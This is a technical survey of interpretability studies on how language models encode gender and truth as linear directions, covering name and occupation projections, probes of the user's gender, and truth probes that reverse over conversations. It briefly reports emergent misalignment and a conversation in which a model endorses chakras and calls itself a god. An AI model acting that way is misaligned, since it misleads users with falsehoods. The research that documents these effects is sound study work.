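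The cosine between two occurrences of a word cannot isolate a concept like gender, because it reflects every effect of context, including topic, grammar and the expected next word. The vector at *doctor* could change direction substantially without moving along the gender direction, and a shift from 0 to 1.4 along that direction might barely affect the cosine if the vector is long. Detecting that shift requires comparing projections on the gender direction at the same layer, in sentences that differ only in gender.

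## A gender direction in language models and how occupations shift it

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) estimated a gender direction in four small open models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini). They projected first names onto this direction and measured how far an occupation mentioned earlier in the text moves a name along it.

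### Nine word pairs in 6,000 contexts

An and colleagues used nine of the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They left out *Mary* and *John* because names shouldn't help define a direction that will be tested on names. A language model produces a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so they averaged each word's vectors over many sentences. They took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each word and copied each sentence with the partner word swapped in. Both words in a pair therefore appear in the same 6,000 contexts, and the topics of the sentences largely cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The swap can make a sentence ungrammatical, as when replacing *her* with *his* turns "they thanked her" into "they thanked his".

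The gender direction is the first principal component of the nine pairs, calculated as in the word2vec study. It explained 32 to 42% of the variance, depending on the model. If the nine differences were perpendicular and equally long, each component would explain 11%. For ten pairs of unrelated words in Llama, the shares of variance declined gradually and no component stood out.

By the same calculation as for the ten word2vec pairs, a first component that explains 32 to 42% of the variance would correspond to a cosine of 0.24 to 0.35 between any two of the nine differences, or an angle of 70 to 76 degrees. The gender direction in these models is therefore a compromise between nine rather different directions. They agree far more than chance would predict, but less than in word2vec, where the first component explained most of the variance.

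An and colleagues don't state which layer their vectors come from, so nobody can repeat their measurement exactly. Lee and colleagues list the layer as one of four things researchers must specify when they claim a linear representation.

### A check on 470 first names

To test whether the direction captures gender beyond the nine pairs, An and colleagues collected 470 first names from US records, ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female. They put each name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged its vectors. They then trained a classifier on 70% of the names to predict whether most people with a given name are women, using either the whole averaged vector or only its projection onto the gender direction. They tested it on the remaining names.

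| Model | Whole vector | Projection on the gender direction | Projection on a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

These are accuracies for logistic regression, averaged over five random splits. Always answering "female" would be right for 54% of the names, so the random direction is useless, as expected. The second principal component was hardly better, at 49 to 58%.

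In OLMo and Phi, the classifier was more accurate with the projection than with the whole vector. The projection is calculated from the vector and can't contain more information, so the likely reason is overfitting. With the whole vector, the classifier had to learn from thousands of coordinates using only 329 training names, while with the projection it only had to choose a threshold. The whole vector's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit, and with more names it might well exceed the projection's. The table is good evidence that the direction carries gender information about names, but it doesn't show that the direction carries all of that information. In word2vec, a great deal of gender information remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the direction.

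Accuracies of 68 to 81% are also modest for this list, because nearly half the names on it are given to one sex at least 98% of the time. Rare names such as *Betzaida* may cause some of the errors, because a tokenizer is likely to split them into pieces. An and colleagues averaged the pieces' vectors, but the causal mask prevents the first piece's vector from reflecting the rest of the name.

The projection also reflects how strongly a name is associated with one gender. In all four models, it correlated with the share of women among people with the name and with the probability the model gave to *female* when asked whether the name was male or female.

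### The same name before and after an occupation

The context test uses prompts of the form "Maria is a nurse. Is Maria male or female?" The name appears once before the occupation and once after it. Because of the causal mask, the vector at the first *Maria* is the same whether she is a nurse or a comedian. At the second *Maria*, attention can bring in information from the occupation.

The 28 occupations and the share of women in each come from Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies from the web. Women make up 91% of its nurses and 21% of its comedians.

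Both occurrences of the name start from the same token embedding, so any difference between their projections comes from what the layers added. But the occupation isn't the only possible cause. The second *Maria* can also attend to the first one, and it follows a different word. An and colleagues therefore included a baseline in which the occupation is simply *person*. Let $p_1$ be the projection of the first occurrence and $p_2$ that of the second. The shift due to *nurse*, beyond the shift that occurs anyway, is

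$$\big(p_2^{\text{nurse}} - p_1\big) - \big(p_2^{\text{person}} - p_1\big) = p_2^{\text{nurse}} - p_2^{\text{person}}$$

The first occurrence cancels, so the comparison that isolates the occupation is between two second occurrences whose sentences differ only in the job.

In all four models, occupations shifted the projections of names towards the gender stereotype. Among names with a similar share of women, projections were more feminine with occupations held mostly by women and more masculine with those held mostly by men. The model's probability of answering *female* also rose after a job like nursing and fell after a job held mostly by men.

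Occupations affected strongly gendered names less than ambiguous ones, except in OLMo, where they changed the answers even for names that are nearly always male or female. Part of this difference may come from measuring probabilities. Suppose an occupation lowers the log-odds of *female* by 1 for every name. The probability falls from 50% to 27% for an ambiguous name with log-odds of 0, but only from 99.3% to 98.2% for a name with log-odds of 5. The projection onto the gender direction is not bounded as probabilities are, so it better measures whether context affects strongly gendered names less.

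It is less clear what the shift consists of. The layers may have added something like "Maria is probably a woman" to the name's vector, or attention may have copied in part of the vector for *nurse*, which already points partly towards *she*. If the copied part has length 3 and a cosine of 0.3 with the gender direction, it raises the projection by 0.9 without any inference about Maria. The change in the answer doesn't show which explanation is right, because the last position of the prompt can attend to *nurse* without going through the name.

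### From a name's projection to a predicted occupation

An and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a name's gender affects the occupation a model predicts. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men, and removed the names and pronouns. They then inserted each of the 470 names into each biography and asked the model for the person's occupation, using about 3.6 million prompts per model.

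The name in a biography affected how often the model recognised the person's occupation. For each occupation, An and colleagues measured the correlation between the share of people with a given name who are women and how often the model recognised the occupation when the biography had that name. In Llama, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians and -0.55 for pastors, so it recognised dietitians more often under feminine names and pastors more often under masculine ones. As an anecdote, which they don't present as typical, they describe a dietitian's biography that mentioned her pregnancy and becoming a mother. Llama still predicted "personal trainer" when the name was *Duc*, *Hunter* or *Dakota*, and "dietitian" when it was *Ivory*, *Laquinta* or *Bonnie*.

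They then looked for the same bias inside each model. For each occupation, they calculated the rank correlation between a name's projection onto the gender direction and the probability of the correct occupation. This gave each occupation a second score, alongside the one from the model's behaviour. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi.

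The projection would still be an unreliable detector of bias. It missed biased predictions for nurses and journalists and flagged unbiased ones for physicians and accountants.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the model uses this direction to choose an occupation. The projection tracks how feminine a name is, so it will correlate with anything else that depends on that. Changing the name also changes its frequency, ethnic associations and number of tokens. To show that the projection matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping the name the same.

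### Several kinds of gender

So far, "gender" has referred to several properties. *Queen* is feminine by definition, which is lexical gender. The name *Maria* usually belongs to a woman, but only by custom. *Nurse* has no lexical gender but is stereotypically feminine. The Spanish word *luna*, "moon", has feminine grammatical gender, which determines the form of its articles and adjectives and has nothing to do with women. A chatbot may also represent the gender of its user. The message "My sister is a plumber and needs a new van" combines a feminine word with a masculine stereotype and doesn't reveal whether the user is a man or a woman.

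The gender direction in An and colleagues' study comes from lexical gender, but it also carries over to names with 68 to 81% accuracy and responds to occupational stereotypes. The model could have one direction for lexical gender, names and stereotypes, or several overlapping ones. In the toy model of *king* and *queen*, royalty changed the projection onto the gender direction only because the two directions weren't perpendicular, and a stereotype could change it for the same reason.

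*Dual Debiasing* (2025), a method for removing bias, assumes that stereotypical and factual gender signals can be told apart. It uses prompts about 219 occupations that are not gendered by definition to find the stereotypical signal, and other prompts to find the factual one, which it tries to preserve.

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) compared the effects of lexical gender and stereotype in a BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 Dutch books. They fitted a linear classifier to the model's final-layer vectors for gendered words such as *koning* and *koningin* ("king" and "queen"), and used the classifier's weights as the gender direction. The classifier was over 92% accurate on words it hadn't seen. They then projected the vectors of occupation words from sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber") onto this direction and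 checked whether the sign of the projection matched the subject's gender.

Dutch has unmarked occupation words, like *loodgieter*, that can refer to anyone. Converting the published accuracies into the share of these words that projected to the feminine side gives:

| Unmarked occupation word | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with mostly men | 7% | 9% |
| Occupations with mostly women | 60% | 60% |

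The stereotype made a difference of more than 50 points, while the subject of the sentence had almost no effect. Information about the subject was available at the occupation word, since BERT has no causal mask and the subject comes first anyway.

A feminine suffix had a large effect on a word's projection. Words such as *directrice* ("female director") projected to the feminine side in 83% of sentences about women in male-dominated occupations. Klein and colleagues warn that their direction may partly reflect word forms. Several of the words that define it, including *koningin*, *prinses* and *barones*, have feminine endings.

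The classifier adds a constant before taking the sign, but the formula for projecting occupations omits it, so zero may be the wrong boundary between masculine and feminine. A misplaced boundary could make unmarked words look masculine by default. It could also hide a shift in the top row of the table, where nearly all the words are on one side. It is a less likely explanation for the lack of a visible shift in the bottom row, where the words are spread over both sides and even a small consistent shift should have moved some of them across.

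This seems to contradict An and colleagues, who found that context moves a vector along a gender direction. But they used much larger models and measured how occupations shift the vectors of names. The Dutch model was trained on only 26 million words, and its last layer may have lost contextual information that a middle layer had. The experiment shows that a direction can separate *king* from *queen* almost perfectly without capturing that a plumber is a woman.

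### Grammatical gender has its own direction

In Spanish and French, every noun has a gender, so a gender direction could easily mix grammatical gender with facts about people. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, estimated the grammatical part separately. They put about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language into short neutral sentences. For each of four BERT-like models, they then took the difference between the mean final-layer vectors of the masculine and feminine nouns.

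Removing this direction reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by 96 to 99%, but 76 to 92% of the gap remained for 100 pairs of occupation words, such as *actor* and *actriz*. This suggests that grammatical gender and the gender of people have different directions, because removing a shared direction should have closed both gaps.

The figure for nouns is less impressive than it looks. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two noun averages, $d$ the direction of length one along it, and $s$ any axis on which to measure the gap. After removing $d$ from every vector, the gap along $s$ is

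$$s \cdot \Delta - (s \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Since $\Delta$ is a multiple of $d$, this is zero for every $s$. Removing a difference of means always closes the gap between the averages that defined it. Xiao and Li tested the direction on held-out nouns, so the result shows that it generalises to new nouns. But the test favours a difference of means over other ways of estimating a direction. When they used the weights of a linear classifier instead, the average reduction in the noun gap fell from 93% to 77%, and that drop is weak evidence about which direction is better.

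The result for occupations is more informative, but the paper describes the measurement inconsistently. One passage describes measuring the remaining gap along the direction just removed, where it would have to be zero. The definition of the score instead uses a separate axis for people's gender, and only this version is compatible with 76 to 92%. Some loss is expected on that axis because *actor* and *actriz* also differ in grammatical gender.

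Xiao and Li tested two closely related languages and no decoder-only models. The problem of mixing grammatical gender with a person's gender hardly arises in English, because English nouns have no grammatical gender. In a multilingual model, a direction estimated from pairs like the Spanish *actor* and *actriz* would contain both.

### The writer's name, the writer's style and the user

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied the gender of the person writing the prompt. They had GPT-4 rewrite requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found to be more common in women's writing, such as *maybe*, *isn't it?* and *we*, and the other avoided them. They then added an instruction to sign off with one of 20 common first names.

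Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the style with 98.8% accuracy but the name's gender with only 71.7%. Van Koevering and Field infer that the model encodes the name's gender much more weakly. However, they trained the probes on the average of all the token vectors in the prompt, which dilutes the name's signal. The name appears in the sign-off instruction at the end, and the causal mask means it can affect only its own vector and those after it. In a prompt of 50 tokens, a projection of 5 at the name alone adds just 0.1 to the average. Hedges and pronouns occur throughout the prompt and affect many vectors. A probe on the name's own token might have been far more accurate.

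The probes for style and name both peaked at layer 5. Van Koevering and Field describe this in one place as a shared representational space and in another as largely perpendicular subspaces. Peak accuracy at the same layer is compatible with either description, since it doesn't measure the angle between the two directions. Both probes were at chance on the averaged token embeddings, before the first layer. This is hard to understand, because words such as *maybe* have their own embeddings, so the average should already reveal the style.

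The name also had almost no effect on the model's responses, whereas the style changed their formality and complexity. This suggests that name and style don't act through a single gender direction, but the two styles differ in many ways besides their association with gender.

A signature is only indirect evidence about the user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) probed for the user's gender more directly. They used introductions in which a simulated user either stated a gender or gave no information. After each introduction, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and trained probes on the vectors there, where the model has access to the whole conversation. In the later layers, the probes were always right.

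After stating a gender at the start, the simulated user made six requests for advice, each about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. When the topics were stereotypical for another gender, such as clothing design for a man, the probe's reading often changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reading was wrong in up to 38.6% of these conversations. Stereotypes also moved the reading in An and colleagues' prompts, through names, but here they did so despite an explicit statement of gender.

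High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents its user. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 that predicted users' age, gender, education and social status with accuracies above 90%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task without a language model, using only short sequences of words and letters from the conversations, and predicted every attribute almost as well. The original probes may therefore have detected wording rather than a representation of the user. This objection is weaker against Neplenbroek and colleagues' result, because they trained their probes on introductions that didn't mention clothing design or any other hobby.

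No study described here estimates all these kinds of gender in one model at one layer and tests each direction on the other kinds. A direction estimated from lexical gender partly carries over to names. In a small Dutch model, such a direction matched stereotypes regardless of the sentence. Grammatical gender is largely separate from the gender of people, at least in Spanish and French. None of these studies measured the angle between the direction for the user's gender and the *she*–*he* direction.

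### What a line with two ends leaves out

A projection is a single number, so everything that isn't clearly masculine or feminine ends up near the middle. A table, a name like *Dakota*, a person whose gender the text hasn't mentioned and a person who is neither a man nor a woman could all have the same projection. Opposite contributions also cancel, so a vector that gets $+1$ from *sister* and $-1$ from *brother* has the same projection as if the text had mentioned neither.

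The way researchers build the direction adds to the problem. Suppose the vectors for *she* and *he* are $c + g$ and $c - g$, where $c$ contains everything the two words share. Subtracting one from the other removes $c$ and leaves $2g$. If singular *they* differs from both words in $c$, a direction built from this subtraction can't capture that difference. Using nine pairs instead of one doesn't help, because each pair still contrasts a female word with a male one. An and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may underrepresent other gender identities.

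Neplenbroek and colleagues used a probe with four classes instead of a single axis: female, male, non-binary and no information. The probe separated non-binary from no information perfectly on the introductions, so the model doesn't put both at the same midpoint. But in Gemma 2 9B, after non-binary users had asked about topics stereotypical for women or men, the probe chose the stereotyped gender in more than 56% of conversations and the users' stated gender in less than 40%.

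Tokenizers often split newer pronouns, such as *xe*, into fragments, so these pronouns have no single input embedding to compare with those of *she* and *he*. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which models given no examples used such pronouns correctly less than 10% of the time.

The masculine and feminine ends of the direction may not be symmetric. Klein and colleagues argue that their Dutch model treats masculine as the default and encodes feminine gender more specifically. When they used classifiers that each relied on one coordinate, many coordinates worked well for recognising masculine words, but only a few did for feminine words. This is weak evidence, because a classifier with an uninformative coordinate may label every word masculine, which gives it a perfect score on masculine words. The idea does fit Dutch usage, where the unmarked word for an occupation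 was historically the masculine one.

One of the nine pairs, *female* and *male*, can refer to sex as well as gender. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models associate words for women and men with sex characteristics, and found a stronger association in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. A direction estimated from such pairs will tend to combine sex and gender, and a projection onto it can't distinguish a statement about someone's body from a statement about their identity.

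## When context changes what a direction reads

When a name follows *nurse*, its projection onto the gender direction becomes more feminine. The vector may have moved while the direction's meaning stayed the same, which is the more natural interpretation, or context may have changed what a position on the direction represents. A single measurement can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Movement and change of meaning

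Suppose the projection of a person's name in context $C$ is

$$p = s_C\, z + o_C$$

where $z$ is the person's gender in the text, $+1$ for a woman and $-1$ for a man, and the scale $s_C$ and offset $o_C$ depend on the context. In neutral text, let the scale be 2 and the offset 0, so that women's names project to 2 and men's to $-2$. If a name's projection then rises from $-2$ to 2, the text may have revealed that the person is a woman, which changes $z$. Or the scale may have changed from 2 to $-2$, in which case the person is still a man and the direction now reads backwards. A change in the offset moves every name by the same amount, so comparisons between names still work but a fixed threshold doesn't.

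Researchers can check whether the scale has changed by using reference words whose gender the context doesn't affect. If *sister* and *brother* keep their projections, the direction still works, at least for those words. Researchers can also train a new probe on vectors from the new context and measure its angle to the old one, or steer with the same direction in both contexts. If later layers still use the direction the same way, steering should have the same effect.

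Interpreting these checks requires knowing the correct value of $z$ in the new context. For gender, this is usually clear from the text. For truth, it is harder to determine because a model may be playing a character who believes something false, and it isn't obvious whether a "truth direction" should then match the facts or the character's beliefs.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They had a language model write the questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and they filtered the results by hand. *Yes* and *No* were therefore correct equally often.

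They gave the model each question twice, once followed by *Yes* and once by *No*, and recorded the token vector at the answer itself. This let them compare both answers to a question, whichever one the model would have chosen. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate factual from non-factual answers. If $\phi$ is the probe's score before the squeeze into a probability, $a^+$ the factual answer to question $q$ and $a^-$ the other one, their margin score is

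$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big(\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big)$$

Suppose the factual answer to one question scores 2.5 and the false one $-1.5$, so the question contributes 4 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to $-0.5$ and 1, the question contributes $-1.5$, and the probe now scores the false answer as more factual.

Since the margin uses differences, any offset that the context adds to both answers cancels. If *Yes* always scored 1 higher than *No* regardless of the facts, that would add 1 for every question whose correct answer is *Yes* and subtract 1 for every other question, and these effects cancel because the questions are balanced. A negative margin therefore means that the order of true and false answers has reversed.

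A very short prompt was enough to cause this reversal. The user announces that today is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two examples follow, and in one of them the Earth is larger than the sun. The separation between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Both results appeared again in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

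With no earlier text, the factual answer is also the one the model is likely to give, so a probe can't distinguish these two properties. Let one coordinate of a vector be $+1$ for factual answers and $-1$ for false ones, and let another be $+1$ for likely answers and $-1$ for unlikely ones. In an empty context the coordinates always agree, so probes with weights $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ give identical scores. On opposite day the coordinates always disagree, so the probe with weights $(0, 2)$ labels factual answers false and false answers factual. Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude from this kind of reversal that the model's beliefs about physics had changed.

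They therefore trained a new probe on both kinds of prompt, with labels that always followed the facts. In the toy example, this rules out $(0, 2)$. But this training separates fact only from properties that reverse on opposite day. The speaker's beliefs don't reverse, since a person playing the game says that the Earth is larger than the sun without believing it, so the new probe could still be tracking what the current speaker believes.

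### Conversations that reverse the answers

Lampinen and colleagues then applied the new probe to longer conversations written by other models or people, which they replayed as though Gemma had taken part. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After each turn, they measured the margin on general questions and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

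The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same. On topic questions it became negative in both conversations. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as these accuracies show:

| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
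| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Scoring the consciousness questions requires assuming that Gemma has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras questions have less ambiguous answers, and the reversal on them was complete, with the model answering every one wrongly by the end of the conversation.

The general questions serve the same purpose as the reference words did for gender. Their stability suggests that context did not reverse the whole direction. However, Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to report partly by how well the probe classified general questions in these same conversations, which favours layers where it still classifies them correctly. Their layer-by-layer analysis makes this less worrying, because the different sets of questions stayed in the same order at every layer after the probe became reliable,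 at around layers 24 to 26 of Gemma's 62.

Further variations tested what triggers the reversal:

- Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, with the user's messages kept as close as possible to the original. The topic questions reversed again, so the effect doesn't depend on foreign text.
- In a scripted debate, two language models argued for and against their own consciousness. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth with the side that Gemma was currently playing.
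- After the chakras conversation, the user announced that it had been an evaluation, and the scripted model criticised its earlier replies. This one exchange moved the topic margin a long way back, though not above zero. The margin on general questions also fell, which nobody had expected, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.
- When the model had merely written a science-fiction story at the user's request, little changed. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect. One about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious had more, but far less than the conversations.

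Gemma 3 12B showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27B model, and the 4B model showed hardly any. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't repeat the conversations on Qwen3 14B because, even with no earlier text, it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly, so there was nothing to reverse.

### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model plays a role and its vectors change to match. If the direction represents what the current speaker holds true, then answers about a topic should reverse when the speaker's opinions do, answers about general facts should stay the same, and the margin should swing during a debate. A story should have little effect, because its author needn't believe it. The results matched all of these predictions. On this account, the direction kept its meaning throughout while the vectors moved along it, and researchers had mislabelled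 the direction.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested role-play directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Darwin. They compared false statements that the character would have believed ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. If a truth probe tracks the speaker's beliefs, the aether statement should score as true while the model plays Darwin.

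On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, although the model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Believed falsehoods did score higher than rejected ones for all 15 characters, a weaker effect in the predicted direction.

The two studies may differ in how firmly the model held its role. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged the fine-tuned model with "Are you sure?", it defended the character's belief only 14% of the time. A more elaborate form of character training raised this to 62%, and the believed falsehoods then rose by 0.12. In the chakras conversation, the model got every topic question wrong, which also suggests that it held its role firmly. If the vectors change only when the model holds a role firmly, the two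 results are compatible, but no experiment has varied how firmly it does so while keeping the questions and the probe the same.

### A probe that never read facts

The opposite-day result showed that a probe can score perfectly on facts while reading something other than truth. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar problem, though the probe there may be reading something different from the opposite-day probe. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B trivia questions, trained a probe on the vectors of its first answers to predict whether they were correct, and froze the probe. A simulated user then asked the model to answer again. If the probe read truth, a repeated wrong answer should get the same low score as before, but the scores of these answers rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

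Part of that rise was unavoidable because the probe had trained on the same answers and scored the wrong ones near zero, so those scores could only go up. When Tran tested only questions the probe had never seen, the score still rose by 0.32. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model is keeping rather than the truth.

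This result holds only in some models. On unseen questions, Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise of 0.12 to 0.20. Qwen2-7B showed no clear effect, scores in Qwen2.5-14B rose or fell depending on the user's message, and scores in Mistral 7B and Phi-4 fell. Truth probes therefore don't always read persistence, but a probe that works on first answers may not measure the same thing one message later.

The reversals also occurred with directions found by Contrast-Consistent Search, a 2022 method that uses no labels. It searches for a direction that gives a question's two answers consistently opposite values. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified general facts well in an empty context. After the long conversations, these directions often did worse than chance on topic questions, and frequently on general questions too.

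Role-play is compatible with the idea that the probe never tracked facts. Its direction may instead represent what the speaker believes, for example about sound in a vacuum. Such a direction would pass every test in an empty context, where the speaker is an ordinary assistant with mostly correct beliefs. Wider training data could distinguish a direction for the speaker's beliefs from one for the facts. If a probe trained on several deep role-plays, with labels that follow the facts, still worked in new ones, that would mean the model kept a separate record of the facts while playing the role.

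### A change in the code itself

If the code changed, a probe trained inside the new context should point in a different direction from one trained outside it. Sturgeon and colleagues found such a difference in Llama 3.3 70B after emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. Truth probes trained before and after the fine-tuning had a cosine of about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Probes retrained after fine-tuning on historical characters stayed close to the original, so retraining a probe doesn't by itself produce such a gap. Unlike a conversation, though, fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

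In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage beforehand. For each statement, they took the vectors at the last position of the prompt and subtracted the one for the false response from the one for the true response. They call the difference a truth vector, and they measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without the passage.

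The two truth vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them dropped sharply towards the middle layers, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B, and then stayed flat or rose again. It never reached zero. The passage also usually lengthened the truth vector, so true and false responses lay further apart.

An angle above zero is weak evidence of a changed code, because each truth vector comes from a single statement. Let the vectors be $t + n$ and $t + n'$, where $t$ is a truth direction that context doesn't affect, and $n$ and $n'$ are remainders that depend on the wording. If the remainders are perpendicular to $t$ and to each other, and both have length $r$, the cosine is

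$$\frac{\lVert t \rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2 + r^2}$$

When $r$ equals $\lVert t \rVert$, the angle is 60 degrees even though the shared direction is the same in both contexts. Averaging the truth vectors over many statements before measuring the angle would remove most of the remainders. Adarsh and colleagues instead measured the angle for each statement and then averaged the angles.

Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the truth vector more than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the models the angle grew again in the later layers. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51, which could account for some of the difference.

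Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, though they did not retrain their probe inside the conversations to compare angles. They fitted another direction, at the last position before the answer, to read whether the correct answer is *Yes*. Adding this direction pushed the model towards *Yes* when there was no earlier text, but towards *No* on chakras questions after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was about the same as with no earlier text.

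A reversed effect means that the later layers responded differently to the same addition, which is the best evidence that context changed how the model uses a direction. The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that this direction tracks the speaker's beliefs, since pushing a speaker to believe a statement should produce *Yes* in any conversation. It would fit a direction that still tracks the facts while the model plays a role that denies every truth about chakras. The result comes from one conversation and was measured at a different position from the margins, so it doesn't establish what explains the margins. Lampinen and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism.

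### Familiar words in a new layout

Context can also spread words' vectors along directions that previously had nothing to do with those words, an effect that the equation for $p$ leaves out. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*; a different group from Park, Choe and Veitch) placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *bird* and *sand*, at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk between adjacent words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list, without mentioning the grid in the prompt.

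They averaged each word's vectors over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages on their first two principal components. With enough words in the prompt, the plot showed the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, *apple* and *orange* were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings suggest. By layer 26, they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring.

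To measure this without relying on plots, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a permitted next word. Accuracy did not follow the curve one would expect if the model were only recalling words it had already seen once or twice.

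A simple process could produce at least part of this layout. In a random walk, every occurrence of *apple* directly follows one of its neighbours. If an attention head copies some of the previous token's vector, the average vector for *apple* includes a share of its neighbours' vectors, and theirs include a share of *apple*'s. The vectors of neighbours then become more alike even if nothing in the model represents a grid.

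Park and colleagues also tested words that the model already arranges in a pattern. Llama represents the days of the week in a circle, so they used contexts that linked the days in a scrambled order. The usual circle remained in the first two principal components, and the scrambled one appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the scrambled order well. Context had added a second circle, which the first two components alone don't show, without moving the days along the original circle or changing what it meant.

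Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the grids in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, then tested whether the models could use them. The models continued the walk well when it formed the start of their own reply, but did much worse when it came in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although the layout in the vectors was just as clear.

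In a harder task, examples after the walk paired each word with the one two steps below it, and the model had to apply this rule to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40%, even on the small grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could apply the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues found that the words' vectors reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. Each new occurrence of a word starts from its token embedding, and these models evidently did not rebuild the whole layout in the examples. A direction that context creates in one part of a text may therefore be missing from the same word's vector later in the text.

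### The second fact, whatever it says

A direction can also have a stable meaning whose details come only from the context. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and compared the vectors at the end of the prompt when the question was about Alice and when it was about Bob. The difference, averaged over many lists, gives a direction.

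One might expect this direction to concern the names, but it concerns the order of the facts. Zhou's hypothesis is that the vector for question $q$ in context $C$ is approximately

$$h(C, q) = c_C + a_{p(q)}$$

where $c_C$ depends only on the context, $p(q)$ is the position in the list of the fact that the question asks about, and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are vectors that all contexts share. Switching from the first fact to the second changes the vector by $a_2 - a_1$, since $c_C$ cancels. The names drop out, so the change should be the same for Petra and Freya as for Alice and Bob. If the two facts swap places, the same pair of questions should change the vector by $a_1 - a_2$, the exact opposite.

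Both predictions roughly held. When the names were new, the change had an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.93 with the direction from other lists, in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. When the facts were swapped, the cosine was between $-0.82$ and $-0.93$. Sentences with two subjects showed that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and the vector for a question about her was closer to the second position in at least 96% of cases.

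Zhou then added $a_2 - a_1$ and similar differences to the vector in new lists of four facts, leaving the question unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the fact he had selected in 84% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36%. Random directions of the same length almost never worked. The foods in the new lists had not been used to compute the differences, so the answer always had to come from the new list.

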